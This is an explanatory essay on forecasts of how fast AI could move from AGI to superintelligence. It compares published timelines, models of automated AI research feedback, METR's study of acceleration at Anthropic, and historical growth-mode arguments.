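| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI, 2029 | Singularity, 2045 | 16 years | Long-run trends in computing continue |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | AI does most professions as well as a typical human | AI greatly surpasses everyone in most professions | 10% chance within 2 years, 75% within 30 | The starting milestone happens |
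| AI Impacts, 2022 | Human-level AI | AI vastly better at all professions | 10% chance within 2 years, 60% within 30 | The starting milestone happens |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Human level, mid-2027 | Superintelligence, early 2028 | Under a year | Companies and countries race |
| AI Futures model, December 2025 | Automated coder, 2031 | Superintelligence, 2034 | 3 years | No treaty |
| *AI 2040*, July 2026 | TED-AI, late 2030 | Superintelligence, early 2031 | 2 months | Companies and countries race |
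| Plan A, July 2026 | TED-AI, 2035 | Superintelligence, 2040 | 5 years | A treaty takes effect and holds |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | SAR, 2027 | TED-AI, with a 35–65% chance before 2028 | Possibly under a year | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

The rows don't all measure the same interval. The December 2025 row starts at automated coding, which comes before AGI, so its three years include the time from automated coding to AGI. The last row ends at roughly the point where Plan A's five years begin.

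Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives its dates in *Introducing AI 2027*. The group released a new model at the end of 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did, largely because the authors had come to expect less help from AI before that point. But by April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

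These changes partly reflect how hard the underlying quantities are to estimate. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, published a simpler model with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR warns that changing a single parameter in the AI Futures model can move its forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether each further doubling in the length of tasks AI can do is easier or harder than the last. The 21-year range for this first milestone is wider than the twelve-year gap between AGI and superintelligence. In METR's simpler model, superintelligence doesn't arrive by mid-2031.

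In November 2026 the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts, mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. According to Mowshowitz, all of the project's forecasters now expected SAR in 2027 unless someone slowed AI down substantially. Lifland's median had been about 2030. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo had thought there was only about a 4% chance that AI progress would speed up as much as it did.

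Mowshowitz thought the change was in the right direction but too large. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra as saying that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. It also reports that Anthropic withheld the most important data behind METR's estimate, and that most people in AI safety still expect the worst risks to be a few years away, not a few months.

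The energy and technology writer Ramez Naam disagrees with the forecasts more fundamentally in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares them with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's tests would predict. Naam thinks real work is messier than benchmarks, which favour neat tasks with clear right answers.

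His data are more relevant to when AGI will arrive than to what happens afterwards. They may still matter for the gap, because every short forecast in the table depends on AI greatly speeding up research. If AI helps less with messy research than with tests, the speed-up might be closer to 13 than to 950. But four months of data from one company can't show whether AI that matches top experts will still help less with messy research, since by definition it would be good at messy work too.

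The November forecast also adds a new way to reach a twelve-year gap. If TED-AI arrived at the end of 2027 and governments still delayed superintelligence until 2040, the gap would be just over twelve years. But governments would have to reach an agreement more than a year earlier than in Plan A, and keep it for longer while top-expert AI already existed. It seems at least as natural to shift the whole plan earlier, so that a five-year pause would run from the end of 2027 to the end of 2032.

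### Is twelve years slow?

Twelve years falls between Bostrom's moderate and slow takeoffs in length, while Plan A's five years would be moderate. Twelve years is long enough to write laws, see some of them fail and replace them, which is more like his description of a slow takeoff. But it may be too short to train a generation of experts or to build international institutions that many countries trust. It is accurate to call the gap "moderate to slow", but "twelve years" is clearer.

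Twelve years is long compared with Davidson's median of three, and very long compared with his guess of less than a year from AGI to superintelligence. But his measure doesn't cover a twelve-year gap after AGI, because it stops at full automation.

Plan A illustrates the problem. Hamamoto reports that AIs and robots do about 20% of all work in 2032, weighted by its value, and about 85% in 2035. Those figures count physical work and actual use, while Davidson counts cognitive tasks that AI could readily do, so AI would probably pass his 20% mark before 2032. By his definition, takeoff would last at least about three years and end around 2035. The five-year pause, the slowest part of the scenario, would come after that, so it would not count as part of the takeoff.

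Christiano's test depends on how world output grows over time, which a twelve-year gap doesn't determine. Suppose output grows by 3% in 2028 and the growth rate rises by half each year after that. Annual growth first passes 100% in 2037, after output has grown more than fourfold in the previous four years, so takeoff is slow. If output instead grows by 3% a year until the end of 2039 and doubles in 2040, it has grown by only 13% in the four years before the doubling, so takeoff is fast. AGI and superintelligence could arrive on the same dates in both cases.

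In Plan A, output grows by about 50% in 2032 and by about 85% around 2033, and governments then limit growth to one doubling a year. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote in the scenario that gives a roughly 200-fold increase in world output during the 2030s. If growth is 3% in both 2030 and 2031, and output doubles every year from 2034 to 2039, the increase over the decade is 188-fold, which is close to the footnote's figure.

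On that reading, the first one-year doubling begins in 2034. Output nearly triples in the four years before that, so Plan A would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. The result depends on the exact dates, and on whether the 50% and 85% apply to the whole world or only to the United States. If the first one-year doubling began in January 2033 instead, output would also have to grow by about 10% a year from 2029 to 2031 for the takeoff to count as slow.

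James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubts that 50% growth in one year is realistic. He thinks even 50% over five years would be extraordinary for a rich country. Growth at that pace would raise output by about 38% in four years. If he is right, Christiano's test would not yield a result during Plan A, because output would not double in four years, let alone one.

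A takeoff that is "slow" in Christiano's sense could still feel fast to people living through it. Kokotajlo expects the period to be "bewildering and scary", and in the scenario only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by 2036 or 2037. Progress in AI capabilities has paused by then, but the disruption continues because most of it comes from people using huge numbers of existing AIs.

The same is true of Cotra's measure, which counts how many years' worth of physical technology arrive in each calendar year. A country full of AIs that match its best scientists and think a hundred times as fast could make very rapid progress in medicine and materials while superintelligence was still years away. Alexander imagines cures for cancer by 2035. This would be closest to what Cotra calls the slow view, because physical technology speeds up before superintelligence arrives, but the twelve calendar years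 could contain far more than twelve years' worth of technological change.

Progress during a twelve-year gap could be uneven or steady, depending on what causes the gap. Under Plan A, AI improves until 2035, stays at about the same level for five years, and then starts to improve again, perhaps very quickly. If technical difficulty caused the gap instead, AI could improve every year, and people could learn from each new system how to handle the next.

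## What would make the passage from AGI to superintelligence fast or slow?

If no treaty holds AI back, the time from AGI to superintelligence depends mainly on how fast research goes once AI does most of it. An AGI could do an AI researcher's job, so each improvement in AI might bring the next one sooner. But researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Economists developed a standard model of these two opposing effects to explain how human research drives economic growth.

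### More researchers, harder problems

Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much a company can get out of a fixed amount of computing power, and let R be research effort. The model is

growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the return to extra effort. If λ is 1, twice as much effort makes software improve twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, software improves only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because many researchers try the same ideas. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and research effort stays the same, the growth rate falls by 29% each time software doubles.

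While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones. The simplest assumption is that R rises in proportion to S, which gives

growth rate of S = c × S^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, each doubling of software takes less time than the one before. If λ is smaller, each takes longer. The table shows ten doublings, which improve software about a thousandfold, when the first takes a year:

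| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% shorter | 16 days | 3.3 years |
| 0 | The same | 1 year | 10 years |
| −0.1 | 7% longer | 1.9 years | 13.9 years |

A difference of about −0.06 would give roughly twelve years. Nobody can measure λ and β well enough to tell −0.06 from zero or a small positive number.

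Nobody knows how many doublings separate AGI from superintelligence either, and how much the number matters depends on λ − β. Another ten doublings would add only about five weeks if λ − β is 0.5, but 28 years if it is −0.1.

The first doubling might also take much less than a year. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms become three to six times as efficient each year, which means a doubling every five to eight months with people still doing much of the work. If automation suddenly multiplied research effort by 100, and λ were 0.5, software would improve ten times as fast and every time in the table would shrink to a tenth. Ten doublings would take four months in the first case and about seventeen months in the last. So a takeoff could be fast even if the loop steadily weakened, provided that automation increased research effort enough at the start. If companies automate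 research gradually, part of that increase will happen before AGI arrives.

### What the estimates say

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought wrote one of the main studies of this loop in 2025, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They combine the two exponents into one number, r = λ/β, which is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. The loop accelerates if r is above 1.

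Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, had estimated r at about 1.4 for computer vision, a field with unusually good data. In a follow-up to the Forethought study, Davidson and Tom Houlden adjusted for differences between that history and a future in which AI does the research. They used a central value of about 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year, those values have very different consequences:

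| r | Source of the value | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Low end of Forethought's range | About 18,000 years |
| 1.2 | Forethought's central value | 6.3 years |
| 1.4 | Epoch AI, for computer vision | 4.8 years |
| 3.6 | High end of Forethought's range | 2.5 years |

In the first row, software progress would nearly stop, and further gains would have to come from more or better chips. Lowering λ to 0.5 cuts the 18,000 years to about 260, which is still effectively a halt.

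The estimates are this uncertain partly because the number of people doing AI research and the computing power available to them grew together for years, which makes their effects hard to separate. If much of the progress came from computing power, r would be lower in a takeoff where the number of AI researchers grows but the number of chips doesn't. A million copies of an AI researcher might also be less useful than a million different people, because the copies could all have the same blind spots. But later AI researchers might be much better than any person, and past data on human teams can't show how much that would help.

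AI could speed up AI research without the speed-up sustaining itself. For example, AI might make every research team three times as productive and still not start a feedback loop, if the next threefold gain needed ten times as much work. METR's *Notes* list a July 2026 piece by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham about a paper that models both how AI could accelerate AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to keep the acceleration going.

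### Waiting for computers, data and laboratories

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas as well as to think. The model can include this by splitting research effort into labour L and computing power for experiments C:

R = L^a × C^(1 − a)

Here a is the share of research that depends on labour. If the supply of chips is fixed, only labour grows with S, and the exponent that determines whether growth accelerates becomes aλ − β. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, ten doublings take 3.3 years if only labour matters (a = 1, exponent 0.5), 10 years if labour and experiments matter equally (a = 0.5, exponent 0), and 13.9 years if labour's share is 40% (a = 0.4, exponent −0.1). A fixed supply of chips can therefore, on its own, stretch a fast takeoff to about the length of the one in the running example.

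This formula may even be too optimistic, because it assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. If every promising idea needs a test of a certain size, a company with a million AI researchers that can run only a hundred tests at once will leave many ideas waiting. But more efficient software reduces the computing power each test needs, and better researchers may need fewer tests or learn more from small ones. How far these effects offset the shortage of experiments is one of the largest open questions about takeoff speed.

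Buying more chips would relieve the shortage. Genewein and colleagues break the recent growth of effective compute into three parts: hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, investment grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. The product is a little over 11, which they round down to 10. The next table uses the unrounded figures to show how long a thousandfold increase would take if some of these trends stopped:

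| Trends that continue | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 11.25-fold | 2.9 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5-fold | 4.6 years |
| Algorithms only | 3-fold | 6.3 years |
| Hardware only | 1.5-fold | 17 years |

Investment growth is the trend most likely to stop, because ten more years at the same rate would multiply spending by almost 10,000. Construction also takes time. An AI might design a much better chip in an afternoon, but its owner would still need a factory that could make it and enough electricity to run it, and chip factories and power stations take years to build. Genewein and colleagues think current investment in energy and very large data centres makes it plausible that effective compute will keep growing tenfold a year until the end of the decade. They consider it equally possible that today's methods will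 reach their natural limits by then.

Data could also run short, since developers have already used much of the good text that people have written. The DeepMind study suggests that AI could make up for this by learning from its own attempts at tasks, in simulations and in the real world. That works best when a computer can check the answer. Naam, in a guest post on the economics blog Noahpinion, expects superhuman AI in such areas, including formal mathematics and parts of programming, because machines can generate unlimited practice there without waiting for people or physical events. Judging whether a research programme will look worthwhile in five years is much harder to practise. Scarce data might therefore delay only some abilities, but that would still postpone superintelligence if the term means excelling in virtually every field.

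Physical experiments are another source of delay. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates a researcher who tests hypotheses one at a time. The researcher picks the best available hypothesis with some probability and otherwise picks at random. In the simulation, greater intelligence raises that probability but doesn't shorten the tests. A researcher with a 90% probability can therefore progress at most nine times as fast as one with a 10% probability, however hard the problem is.

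Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, then compared digital research, where a test takes one unit of time, with physical research, where it takes 100. Even a researcher who always chose perfectly needed 902 units to finish the physical research, compared with 9.4 for the digital. Requiring approval for some steps cut the better researcher's advantage in digital work from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because someone who wastes little time on bad ideas spends most of their time waiting for permission.

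The hundredfold gap between digital and physical research follows almost directly from the assumption that physical tests take a hundred times as long. A real laboratory could run many tests at once, replace some with simulations, or invent a quicker test, though nobody can find out in a week whether an implant lasts ten years in the body. The argument is stronger for medicine, materials and weapons than for AI software, where most tests are digital, and Luuk accepts that purely digital research can go much faster. Physical trials might therefore slow a superintelligence's research without much delaying its arrival.

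### Four routes past AGI

Which of these factors would slow progress most depends on how AI gets past the human level. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes, which could operate at the same time.

The first is to scale up AGI by giving the same kind of system more computing power. Its speed depends heavily on chips, electricity and money, and on how much ability each increase in computing power adds. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold annual growth in compute produces one step a year, and progress looks steady. If ability instead grows in proportion to compute, it multiplies by ten each year. The study finds no definite answer, and notes that the laws relating performance to computing power have predicted progress well over limited ranges but sometimes fail.

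On the second route, researchers find a new paradigm, a fundamentally different way of building AI. Nobody can schedule such a discovery. It might remove a bottleneck, for example if the new systems learned from far less data.

The third route combines large numbers of AGIs into something more capable than any one of them, much as a company can do what no employee could do alone. Falling computing costs would make this much easier. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A collective could then divide a huge programming project among millions of workers. It would gain less on a problem where each step depends on the one before, and its members would need a way to notice when many of them had made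 the same mistake.

Recursive improvement, the fourth route, is the feedback loop in the model. It can start before AI replaces any researcher, for example when one generation of AI prepares better training data for the next.

All four routes involve compounding growth, so small errors in a forecast quickly become enormous. If effective compute grows fivefold a year for twelve years, it increases about 240-million-fold. At twentyfold a year, the increase is about 17 million times larger. Genewein and colleagues warn that the average or middle forecast may then be of little use to decision-makers.

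### When very little research is left

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects the second route to be so quick that the other three hardly matter. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argues that today's language models won't become superintelligent, but that a different kind of AI, which learns more like the human cortex, eventually will. Once this new kind of AI does anything impressive, he thinks it will need almost no further research to reach superintelligence, and he guesses between zero and thirty person-years.

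The race timeline in *AI 2040* implies far more research. By the calculation in the previous section, its last step takes nearly 160 years of research at today's pace. If today's pace means the output of a company with 1,000 researchers, that is about 160,000 person-years, or more than 5,000 times Byrnes's highest figure. If he is right, the exponents in the feedback model make little difference, because thirty people could finish the work in a year without any help from AI.

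Byrnes's main reason is the human brain. People went from stone tools to spacecraft with roughly the same brains, so they can apparently master new fields with a single learning method that nobody has to redesign for each one. Byrnes infers that the method must be fairly simple and that its power comes from what it learns. Someone who found it could run it on the chips, data centres and software tools that already exist for language models.

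The history of deep learning gives an obvious reason for doubt. A neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, but it took about a decade of larger training runs and thousands of smaller ideas to produce language models that most office workers would find useful. A new paradigm might need a similar period of improvement, even if its central idea were simple. Byrnes could reply that the field had few suitable chips and little money in 2012 and now has far more of both. That makes a shorter period likely, but thirty person-years would still be extraordinarily little work.

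His view is hard to test in advance. Smooth growth in language models wouldn't count against it, because he expects the jump to come from something else. His view also allows for a long wait for AGI followed by a very short takeoff. If the passage from AGI to superintelligence took twelve years, that would be strong evidence against him, unless governments or companies had chosen to wait.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

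The most detailed outside investigation of the feedback loop took place at Anthropic, where four METR researchers worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They set out to measure whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of the change was due to AI, and whether any bottleneck was likely to stop it. METR published its report on 5 November.

According to the report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic gave the researchers benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of past gains in training efficiency, and figures for staff, computing power, the amount of code, and spending on AI agents. The researchers also interviewed about fifteen key staff. Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive in a few cases.

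METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

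Anthropic had published a lower figure, 1.7, with its model Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It estimated that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called that number very uncertain.

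If Anthropic now makes two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year, and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, then AI adds about 0.8 years of progress per year. If the speed-up is only 1.3 times, the same share is about a quarter of a year. Both cases fit the published range, but the first would be a major change in how research works, while the second would be much closer to the effect of a very good new tool.

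Other evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI helps a great deal but doesn't work alone. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains that, on Anthropic's own scale, AI "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude led 26% of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, but had not reached full autonomy in any area. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR considered those answers very weak evidence, partly because one person's time savings don't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

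The counts of code are harder to dismiss. Anthropic said its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) argues that this implies each researcher's output had more than doubled, if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. For example, if coding accounts for a third of research output in the same kind of formula as above, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^(1/3), or 2. Kwa presents the argument as his own opinion, and some of his METR colleagues disagree. The assumption about quality is the weak point, because AI can easily produce wordy code.

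Controlled experiments have found smaller gains, though with older AI. METR (2026) compared how long experienced programmers took to complete tasks with and without AI. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In a later round, programmers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but both estimates were uncertain enough that the true effect could have been zero. The benefit may also have been much larger, because the programmers and tasks that would have gained most from AI were often missing from the later study. The same research found that people's own estimates of their gains can be quite unreliable, which is a reason to be careful with the figure of twelve.

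The report's greatest weakness is that outsiders can't check it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version of the roughly hundred-page report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give rivals "a roadmap" for going faster. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic offered one of the METR co-authors a job during the project, which the co-author declined. METR has since changed its rules to require anyone in that position to step aside.

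Several things make the report more believable. According to Mowshowitz, METR's researchers hadn't expected a substantial acceleration and changed their minds after seeing the data. They also didn't simply accept the company's account. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that they concluded a public risk report from August had understated the acceleration overall. METR also said its own figure might be too high, because the index favours tasks with easily checked answers and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow.

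Even if the figure of two is exactly right, it doesn't show that λ exceeds β. When AI goes from contributing almost nothing to contributing a lot, research speeds up even if new ideas are quickly getting harder to find. The pace could then level off once AI was already providing the easy kinds of help. A clean test would require an AI company to keep staff, spending and computing power constant and see whether each better model still made the next one arrive sooner, which no company is likely to do. METR found no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project and it had little confidence in the result.

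### A weaker loop at OpenAI?

Later in November, OpenAI published its own data, which were richer than Anthropic's. Mother Jones reports that, on a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress. Its researchers still found AI valuable, and many employees used AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. If AI help by itself reliably doubled the pace of research, OpenAI should have seen a similar effect.

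Naam writes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading models, which is usually easier than extending the lead. He summarises an analysis by economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but left open how much of the gain came from AI.

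That finding can be consistent with METR's, because METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, and a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Money spent on running AI agents is harder to classify. An economist could count it as an input, while METR could count the work it buys as help from AI.

A change of method can also speed up progress without any feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results on four measures of AI ability and checked which curve best predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. METR's comparison period runs to October 2025, well after those models appeared, so their arrival probably doesn't explain all of Anthropic's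 later gain.

Naam's main evidence against an approaching intelligence explosion is how often AI finishes real research tasks at OpenAI without help. Naam found that between January and July 2026, OpenAI's models succeeded on their own in only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than fifteen minutes. They could complete tasks that would take a person about fifteen minutes 80% of the time, and their results in July were close to those for the whole period. Using later data and allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, Naam put the task length for 80% success at sixteen minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google.

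Extrapolating from benchmarks, Naam gets task lengths 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. METR had expected some gap, perhaps as much as tenfold, because its task lengths reflect how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and a specialist would be quicker. METR has also found that maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in one popular benchmark.

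These figures are good evidence that AI couldn't yet run a research programme by itself in 2026, but weaker evidence about how much it speeds up people's work. If an AI does six hours of work and needs one correction from a researcher, it fails a test of working without help but may still save the researcher most of a day. Staff may also give harder tasks to better models, so the success rate could stay flat while the models improved.

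Naam also estimates the strength of the loop directly. On the best current data, he thinks it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. That could mean, for example, that each improvement in AI leads to another a tenth to a fifth as large, and so on, in which case the later improvements would together add only 11% to 25% to the original gain. He expects AI to improve itself without human help at some point, but doubts that this would run away to superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough. Byrnes expects such a breakthrough, so he can disagree with Naam about takeoff even if they agree about language models.

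The passage could still be fast even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself. Naam still expects AI to progress incredibly fast compared with nearly any other technology. Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's post, is undecided about an explosion but thinks the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" either way. If chips and algorithms kept improving and investment kept growing at the rates in the DeepMind study, effective compute would grow a thousandfold about every three years. The passage would then take twelve years only if superintelligence were very far above AGI or at least one of those trends weakened considerably.

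## Can the seventy years tell us anything about the twelve?

A twelve-year passage from AGI to superintelligence can be called either fast or slow. It is fast compared with the seventy years from narrow AI to AGI, because it takes about a sixth as long, but it can be slow compared with the time people need to respond, because it spans three American presidential terms.

A country that needs eight years to train enough inspectors for its AI laboratories has time to do it in a twelve-year takeoff, and one that needs twenty years does not, whether the era before AGI lasted seventy years or seven hundred. The length of that era therefore doesn't show whether twelve years is enough, though it might help estimate how long the takeoff is likely to last.

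### Eras that keep getting shorter

The main historical argument for using the past in this way comes from economic growth. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over the past two million years. He found that three periods of exponential growth, which he calls growth modes, describe the record well:

| Growth mode | Began to dominate | Time for output to double | Doublings |
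|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 4856 BC | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | More than 9.2 |

In Hanson's preferred model, industry didn't dominate until 2020. That date looks odd because a mode "dominates" only when it contributes more to output than the older modes do, and in this model industry took over gradually.

World output grew by a factor of a few hundred in the hunting era and again in the farming era. That growth took about two million years in the hunting era and less than 7,000 in the farming era, so it happened almost 300 times as fast. If growth speeds up by as much in the next era as it did in the earlier ones, world output will double every one to two and a half weeks.

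Twelve years looks slow compared with this pattern. Output doubled 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. If AI progress sped up by either factor after AGI, progress that once took 72 years would take three and a half or six months, whereas making it in twelve years would be only a sixfold speedup.

Hanson's test of his models on data that stopped in 1900 gives good reason not to rely on the pattern. A version with four modes instead of three predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the actual figure was 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the industrial transition forty years too late. He concluded that the models estimate growth rates better than timing, but comparing seventy years with twelve depends on timing.

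The forecasts also depend on how one divides the past. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting put its arrival between 2067 and 2120. With four modes, the next mode's doubling time could be anything from about 18 days to four years. In a later version of the paper, Hanson wrote that history only "weakly suggests" a much faster mode within the next century.

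In *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky questions whether there were separate modes at all. He accepts that the industrial era has been much shorter and faster than earlier ones, but notes that continuous acceleration could have produced the same record. Growth has been roughly constant since 1900, according to *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, a report from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The past 120 years alone would give little reason to expect another acceleration. People also tend to divide recent history more finely than the distant past, which makes recent eras look shorter.

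The record is still useful for testing forecasts. Someone who expects the next stage of AI to take twelve years should be able to explain why it will be so much shorter than the last one, and someone who expects two months has far more to explain. Hanson's growth modes are a reason to take such explanations seriously, since growth has sped up enormously before, but forecasters still have to provide them.

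### Two intervals with little in common

The seventy years run from the Logic Theorist to AGI, and the twelve from AGI to superintelligence. The second interval may be shorter because it requires a smaller gain in ability, even if progress doesn't speed up. No usable scale measures both gains. The Legg-Hutter score would cover both, but nobody can calculate it. Forecasters can use a cruder unit that exists before and after AGI, such as effective compute, as Davidson does for the years before full automation, but they still have to guess how much ability each tenfold increase will add.

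The seventy years are also nearly all history, while the twelve are a projection. We can still compare them. If a projection requires progress six times as fast as in the past, it makes sense to ask what would speed it up. But the best-known projection that ends in 2040 depends on a treaty, and we can learn very little from past research about how long governments would choose to wait, which could be five years or thirty.

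AI has gone from narrow to general at most once, so nobody knows whether seventy years is typical. But one case can show that superhuman performance at one difficult intellectual task doesn't always bring general ability soon afterwards. A chess program had a higher rating than any human player by 2006, and twenty years later people were still arguing about whether AGI existed. To learn how much such periods vary, we need more cases, and individual skills can provide some.

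A more serious problem is that people did almost all the research in the first interval, whereas AI would do most of it in the second. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted on Noahpinion, argues that an automated researcher would work about ten times as fast as a person and without breaks, so it would do roughly fifty times as much each week. The first interval was long partly because it takes years to educate a scientist, which wouldn't limit the second.

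One good reply, from a participant in a forum discussion about takeoff, is that AI takes over research when it becomes better at it than people are, so at first it should improve AI at about the same pace as people did. If it could have gone much faster, it would have taken over earlier. If this argument is right, we can estimate how fast a takeoff begins from the pace of progress in the last year or two before AGI, rather than from the average since 1956.

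Another participant compared AGI to a locomotive with a missing part. People can push it at one kilometre an hour, but once someone fits the part, it accelerates to a hundred without ever travelling steadily at twenty. Others answered that early steam engines wasted most of their fuel and could only pump water, and that engineers took decades to make them powerful enough to pull a train. The AI systems of 2026 look more like those early engines, because they already do part of the research at leading companies. If AGI requires a new kind of AI, as Byrnes expects, the locomotive may be the better comparison.

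### How much work fits into twelve years?

A calendar comparison treats every year as equal, although far more people worked on AI in 2026 than in 1956. Suppose research effort grows by a fraction g each year, both before and after AGI. The effort in the next twelve years, divided by the effort in the previous seventy, is

((1 + g)^12 − 1) / (1 − (1 + g)^(−70))

If effort never grows, the answer is 12/70, or 0.17. The table gives the result for other growth rates:

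| Yearly growth in effort | What has grown at about this rate | Effort in the next 12 years compared with the previous 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.17 times |
| 4.7% | Scientific journals, doubling every 15 years | 0.77 times |
| 5% | – | 0.82 times |
| 7.2% | Engineers in the US, doubling every 10 years | 1.3 times |
| 14% | AI researchers, if 10 people became 100,000 | 3.9 times |
| 20% | – | 7.9 times |
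| 300% | Computing power used to train leading models | 17 million times |

The next twelve years contain more effort than the previous seventy if growth is above about 6% a year.

Hanson took the figures for journals and engineers from a 1963 book by the historian of science Derek de Solla Price. They describe science and engineering as a whole, but AI grew from a much smaller base. The organisers of the Dartmouth workshop asked for funding for ten people. There is no agreed count of AI researchers today, but if there are 100,000, their number has grown by an average of 14% a year since the workshop. A count of 10,000 would make the effort in the next twelve years 2.3 times that of the previous seventy, and a count of a million would make it 6.2 times. Unless the count is near 10,000, AI is closer to the 20% case than to the 5% case.

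The computing power used to train leading models has grown much faster. The table uses fourfold growth a year, the low end of Sarma and colleagues' range. That rate is unlikely to continue for twelve years, because companies would run out of money and electricity long before they had used 17 million times as much computation as in all previous years.

But the twelve years would contain more computation than the past even if growth stopped immediately. When computation has been growing fourfold a year, the latest year accounts for about three quarters of all the computation used so far, so twelve more years at the same level would use about nine times as much as the whole past. Whether one counts people or computing power, then, twelve years is probably not a small amount of AI research compared with the previous seventy.

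Progress may grow more slowly than effort, however. If new ideas get harder to find, each further advance may require total effort to double. If effort grows 20% a year, the total since the first year doubles about 21 times over seventy years and about three more times over the next twelve. The later period therefore has about 15% as many doublings as the earlier one, close to the 17% we get by dividing twelve years by seventy. So the simple comparison of years may be roughly right, provided that effort grows steadily and each doubling of the total brings a similar gain. The standard model of research implies equal gains per doubling when λ, the return to extra effort, is 1.

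Effort probably wouldn't grow steadily once AI could do the research. In the race timeline of *AI 2040*, nearly 160 years of research at today's pace fit into two months. Anyone who rejects that estimate needs another, and nothing that happened between 1956 and 2026 shows how quickly a workforce of AI researchers would grow.

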